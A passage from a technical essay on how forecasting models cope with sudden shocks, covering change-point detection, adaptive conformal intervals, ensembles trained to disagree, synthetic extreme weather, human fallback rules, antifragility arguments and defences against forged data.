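| Online change-point detection | Each new observation and an assumed rate of change | How much past data the forecast relies on | Can discard good data after a false alarm |
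| Adaptive conformal inference | Whether each outcome fell inside the predicted range | The width of the range | Needs many prompt outcomes |
| Diversified ensemble | Examples of unfamiliar inputs | Stated uncertainty away from the training data | Several networks and extra tuning |
| Synthetic extremes | A simulator | The training data | Computing time, and the simulator's errors |
| Fallback rule | An alarm | Who or what makes the decision | False alarms and staff time |

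### Estimating when the data last changed

A model that averages its whole history adapts slowly to a lasting change, because the old data outweigh the new. Online change-point detection reduces the influence of old data once they no longer seem to apply. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, do this by tracking the run length r, the number of observations since the last change-point. Their algorithm gives a probability to every possible run length. When a new observation x arrives, each run either continues or ends:

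weight of r + 1 = P(r) × p(x|r) × (1 − H)

weight of 0 = sum over all r of P(r) × p(x|r) × H

Here p(x|r) is the probability density at x under a forecast based on the last r observations. H is the chance that a run ends at any given step, so H = 0.004 if runs last 250 observations on average. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities. The overall forecast is the average of the forecasts for all run lengths, weighted by these probabilities.

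Suppose a sensor's readings have averaged 0 for a long time, with a noise standard deviation of 1, and the average then jumps to 4. At the start of a new run, the model assigns equal probability to every average from −50 to 50.

| | Density if the old run continues | Density if a new run has begun | Probability of the new run | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | | | 0.4% | 0 |
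| First reading of 4 | 0.00013 | 0.01 | 23% | 0.9 |
| Second reading of 4 | 0.00013 | 0.28 | 99.8% | 4.0 |

The second reading is much stronger evidence because the new run now predicts values near 4. If the second reading had been 0, the probability of a new run would have fallen back to 0.4%.

A single outlier can do more damage. After a reading of 10, the algorithm assigns a probability of nearly 1 to a new run having begun. If the next reading is 0, it infers another change-point and starts again with one observation, having discarded the long history that was still valid. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) extends the method to data that contain outliers. The range assumed for new runs also limits the estimate. If the average jumped to 80, the algorithm would detect a change, but its estimate could never exceed 50,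 the top of that range. Adams and MacKay avoid this limit by using a normal distribution.

The computation needed for each step grows with the number of observations, but dropping the least probable run lengths keeps the average per step roughly constant. *BLAST* (2025) applies the same recursion to small images and runs in seconds.

In 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, the estimated run length dropped to zero where the average shifted abruptly. The forecasts became more uncertain right after each change, when there were few data from the new run. Adams and MacKay also applied the algorithm to stock returns and coal mine disasters, but didn't compare its forecasts with those of other methods.

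### Widening prediction intervals after misses

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a range around its forecast. If 90% of past errors were smaller than 5, for example, the range is the forecast plus or minus 5. This works as long as new errors resemble old ones, which a shock can change overnight. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the range after every outcome:

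α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

The target miss rate is α, here 0.1, and err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The next range is wide enough to cover a share 1 − α_t of past errors. With a step size of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and widens the range, while a hit raises α_t by 0.0005 and narrows it.

Suppose past errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a shock then makes every forecast wrong by 6.

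| Misses in a row | α_t | Range around the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | ±1.64 |
| 10 | 0.055 | ±1.92 |
| 20 | 0.010 | ±2.58 |
| 22 | 0.001 | ±3.29 |
| 23 | Below 0 | Unlimited |

If the set of past errors stays fixed, the method eventually repeats a cycle of nine unlimited ranges and one miss. This gives exactly 90% coverage but doesn't show how large the errors are. In their stock market test, Gibbs and Candès used the latest 1,250 errors, so the set gradually took in errors made after the shock. If the set were updated this way in the example, the range would reach 6 after 19 misses.

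Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of misses over T forecasts differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(Tγ),

whatever process produces the data. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, this is 181/T, which is more than 1 for the first 180 forecasts and therefore says nothing about them. The same proof gives a tighter limit on misses alone, at most 0.1T + 21. Over 10,000 forecasts, the extra 21 are negligible. But they also allow every one of the first 23 forecasts after a shock to miss, and those may be the ones that matter most. A step size ten times larger would make the range unlimited after three misses, but it would also make the range swing widely after ordinary bad luck.

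A short run of misses would also barely show in the tests on real data. In forecasts of the volatility of Fannie Mae shares, the adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90% through the 2008 crisis, while a fixed method's did not. But Gibbs and Candès measured coverage over 500-day windows, in which 20 consecutive misses lower the figure by less than 4 percentage points.

Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, removed the need to pick one step size. Their newer method runs eight step sizes in parallel, from 0.001 to 0.128, and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. In simulations with sudden jumps, it tracked the changes better than two competing methods. On stock data, coverage was close to 90% at almost every value of α_t. This is good evidence that, in ordinary use, such methods don't reach 90% coverage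 only by alternating between ranges that are too wide and too narrow, as critics had suggested.

Wider ranges are less informative, even when they are justified. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) used the 2021 method to predict scores for AI agents. After a release of the coding tool Windsurf, the ranges widened by 35% within six hours and settled over 48 hours. In stable periods, they were 8% wider than those of a fixed method. *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that after a simulated change-point, both methods from Gibbs and Candès restored coverage mainly by widening all their ranges, even for cases that were still easy to predict.

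Knowing the date of a change in advance does not always help a model adjust to it. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (Li, 2026) studied changes that authorities had announced beforehand. After Australia's electricity market moved to five-minute settlement, a fixed range meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered only 51.5% over the next 400 days. But across nine announced changes in power markets and at a central bank, restarting the adaptive method on the date of the change produced a detectable gain only at the one large break.

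Li also shows that the right restart depends on the goal. Recomputing the range from the errors since the change suits someone who needs the next range to be reliable. With n independent errors, its coverage comes within about 1/√n of the target, up to a constant factor. Restarting the adaptive method brings the overall share of misses to the target faster, at a rate of 1/n, but doesn't guarantee that the next range will be reliable.

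A model can skip some of this relearning if it has seen a similar state before. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) proposes a method that keeps a separate α_t for each state, such as calm or turbulent, and switches between them when it predicts a change of state. This can shorten the period of poor coverage if the prediction is right and the stored value is close to the best one, but there is no stored value for an unprecedented event.

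### Networks trained to disagree

The method in *Handling Black Swan Events in Deep Learning with Diversely Extrapolated Neural Networks*, called DENN, trains the networks in an ensemble to disagree outside the training data, where they might otherwise agree on a wrong answer. A reference network g first learns the training data. Each member f of the ensemble then minimizes

error on the training data + λ × similarity to g at selected unfamiliar inputs.

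For numerical predictions, the similarity at an input x is exp(−(f(x) − g(x))²/2σ²). It is 1 when the predictions match, 0.61 when they differ by σ and 0.01 when they differ by 3σ. Increasing the difference further barely lowers the similarity, so σ largely determines how much disagreement the training encourages. The designers choose σ, just as they choose a Gaussian process's prior.

The unfamiliar inputs can be training examples with added noise or examples from another dataset. In a small regression test, the researchers trained 50 networks on ten points from a curve with two peaks, one of them outside the data. DENN's range of predictions covered the missing peak, while the ranges from several standard ensembles were far too narrow.

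In another experiment, networks trained on handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs, were tested on letters. Uncertainty was measured as entropy, which is 0 for complete certainty and 2.3 when all ten digits are equally likely. The individual networks averaged 0.04 on the letters, so they typically assigned nearly all the probability to one digit, but their predictions differed so much that the combined prediction had an entropy of 1.56. Accuracy on digits was 98.7%, compared with 98.6% for an ordinary ensemble.

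In a third test, networks learned to steer a simulated robot arm toward a red target. An ordinary ensemble was more confident when the target was blue than when it was red. DENN, which had been trained with green targets as examples of unfamiliar inputs, was less confident with blue targets and with red rectangles in place of red spheres. The shape result is encouraging because DENN's training hadn't included a change of shape. Still, clothing and green targets are fairly similar to the letters and blue targets used in the tests, and the designers of a real system may not know what kind of novelty to prepare for.

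DENN needs roughly one additional training pass per step for each network, as well as separate data for training, unfamiliar inputs and tuning. A larger λ also made the networks less certain about familiar red targets. The method indicates when a prediction is unreliable but doesn't supply a better one.

### Synthetic storms and heat waves

Engineers can also simulate extremes before they happen. Hakim and Agrawal produced their Sandy-like version of Hurricane Fiona by changing the starting weather to minimize a score. The score rose with the distance from a target intensity near Sandy's landfall and with the size of the changes. The resulting storm had a central pressure of 919 hectopascals. When they penalized the changes five times as strongly, the pressure was about 940, close to Sandy's.

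Such a storm is physically possible in the model, but the method doesn't measure how probable it is. Hakim and Agrawal also changed the starting temperatures at random 1,000 times, by similar amounts, and none of these changes produced anything close to it. Their model's grid points were about 300 kilometers apart, too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. When they ran the same starting conditions on a finer grid, the storm was somewhat weaker, at 929 hectopascals.

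In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) simulated extreme heat waves and estimated their probabilities. They ran 400 simulations in a physics-based climate model. At intervals, a fast AI model forecast which were heading toward a heat wave, and the program copied those and stopped less promising ones. It also kept track of the copying so that two copies of one simulation didn't count as two independent events.

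The method's estimates were accurate for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary simulations were reliable only to about once in 50 years. The method produced examples of once-in-10,000-year heat waves more than 100 times as efficiently as ordinary simulation. The AI model used alone gave wrong frequencies even for heat waves expected about once a decade, but it could identify promising simulations without getting the overall climate right.

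Both studies propose training on their synthetic events, but neither tests whether this improves forecasts of real ones. FourCastNet lost its skill after researchers removed strong cyclones from its training data, which gives some reason for hope because it shows that suitable examples can make a large difference. But those examples came from a reconstruction of real weather, and a network trained on simulated storms could also learn the simulator's mistakes, such as a poorly represented hurricane core. Lancelin and colleagues say their work doesn't address how well their climate model's extremes match real ones.

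Probabilities matter for training as well. If engineers add thousands of synthetic storms without accounting for how rare they are, a model may start to forecast such storms too often. Unlike the altered hurricanes, the heat waves come with the weights needed to correct for this. Both methods also need someone to specify the kind of event to look for, so they suit gray swans better than events nobody has imagined.

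A convincing test would replace a class of real extreme events in the training data with synthetic ones, then measure how well the model forecasts the real events that were left out. It should also count false alarms on ordinary days.

### Handing the decision to a person or a simpler model

A fallback rule takes the decision away from the model when there are signs that the model may be wrong. These signs might include an input outside the training range, a high probability of a change-point, or strong disagreement among networks. In the robot arm test, the rule was to ask for a human demonstration whenever the disagreement passed a threshold. This rule would have worked badly with the ordinary ensemble, which was more confident about the unfamiliar blue targets than about the red ones.

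*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) uses prediction ranges to detect change by checking whether the recent share of misses is too far from the target. Suppose a company makes a daily forecast with a 90% range and raises an alarm if at least 6 forecasts miss in a block of 20 days. If misses are independent and the model still works, a false alarm occurs in about 1 of every 89 blocks, or once in five years. If coverage falls to 51.5%, as in the Australian case, the alarm goes off 97% of the time, but it can be delayed by up to 20 days.

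The same rule would give a retailer with separate forecasts for 1,000 stores about 11 false alarms every 20 days, and staff might stop taking them seriously. Real crises make this worse because many alarms go off at once. Reviewers who can check 50 cases a day can handle alarms on 1% of 2,000 cases (20) but not on 30% (600). The University of Michigan faced a similar overload in April 2020, when it paused its sepsis alerts.

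Raising the alarm threshold reduces the workload but misses more real problems. It is often better to group alarms that probably share a cause, so that one person can investigate the whole pattern. An alarm that checks only inputs can also miss a conditional shift, which is a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. Engineers also need to test the fallback under the same shock, because a simpler model may depend on the same outdated data, and a person may have no more experience of the event than the model does.

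### The case for systems that gain from shocks

Taleb coined the word "antifragile" for things that improve when exposed to disorder, rather than just survive it. Jin and Lee (2025) argue in *Position* that AI safety should aim for antifragility. They object to treating safety as a test that a model passes once before release, because environments change and attackers find new methods.

One approach measures safety by the gap in real-world results between the best possible policy and the policy that looks best in the developers' model of the world. A fast loop improves the policy within that model, and a slow loop revises the model itself. A system is antifragile if the average gap shrinks over time and fragile if it grows.

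The central claim is that more training on familiar data can't close the gap if the model treats the dangerous states as impossible, just as more precise default rates would not have helped AIG. This is correct, but it follows almost directly from the assumption that the model keeps discounting those states. The claim also applies only to familiar data, so observations of the dangerous states themselves could help, as long as the developers changed the model that ruled them out.

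Jin and Lee call black swans inevitable in complex systems. They rely on a theorem showing that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a distorted model in which the best policy is disastrous in reality. But the theorem doesn't prove that any particular system has such a model.

Jin and Lee's practical advice is more persuasive than the theorem. They recommend repeated stress tests in simulations or at small scale, where failures are recoverable, along with outside testers, benchmarks that change over time, a shared record of known weaknesses, and fallback modes for situations with little feedback. They argue that frequent updates can't replace these measures, because updates only react to known problems and new ones can appear faster than developers fix them. Simulated stress tests have a related limit, since a simulator can reveal only the failures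 it can represent.

*Preparing for Black Swans* (Jin, 2024) defines antifragility more strictly, using regret, the extra loss compared with always knowing the best action. A system is antifragile if its regret grows less than proportionally as the environment becomes more variable. For example, if regret grows with the square root of variability, four times the variability only doubles the regret. That would be valuable, but the system in this example still does worse as variability increases, so it doesn't gain from shocks in Taleb's sense.

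Jin reviews proofs that no method can achieve even this when changes are completely unpredictable or an opponent chooses them. Real environments often have patterns that a system can exploit, but Jin warns that assuming such patterns may rule out the surprises the system is meant to handle. Jin and Lee also call the design of antifragile systems an open problem, because catastrophic mistakes provide little feedback and adversaries may adapt faster than developers can revise their models.

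### Noise and planted data

A system that learns quickly from real shocks is also more easily misled by noise. In the change-point example, raising H, the assumed probability of a change at each reading, from 0.004 to 0.1 increases the probability of a change after one reading of 4 from 23% to 89%. But with the higher H, a reading of 3.5 is also enough to make a change more likely than not, and noise alone produces a reading at least that far from the average about once in 2,150 readings.

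An attacker can exploit this. One forged reading of 10 would make the change-point algorithm discard years of valid data. With adaptive conformal inference, an attacker could make the range unlimited, and therefore useless, by causing 23 misses in a row. Keeping outcomes artificially calm for 200 forecasts would instead raise α_t from 0.1 to 0.2. This would narrow the range in the earlier example from ±1.64 to ±1.28 and leave the model overconfident just before a real shock.

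Waiting for more evidence protects against isolated errors but delays the response to real events, and a patient attacker can keep supplying false data. Independent sources are a better defense. If a system uses the median of five sensor readings, forging one or two can't push the estimate outside the range of the untampered readings. A real jump that reaches all five sensors still changes the estimate immediately. This defense fails if the sensors share software that the attacker controls.

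Engineers can also design a system to respond faster when the response is easier to undo. After one report of an event far outside its expected range, the system could widen that range or ask a person to check, since both steps are easy to reverse. It could wait for independent confirmation before changing its weights, because retraining can damage old skills and teach the model falsehoods that are hard to correct. An attacker could still send enough false reports to keep the system in this cautious state, or to make the staff ignore its alarms.
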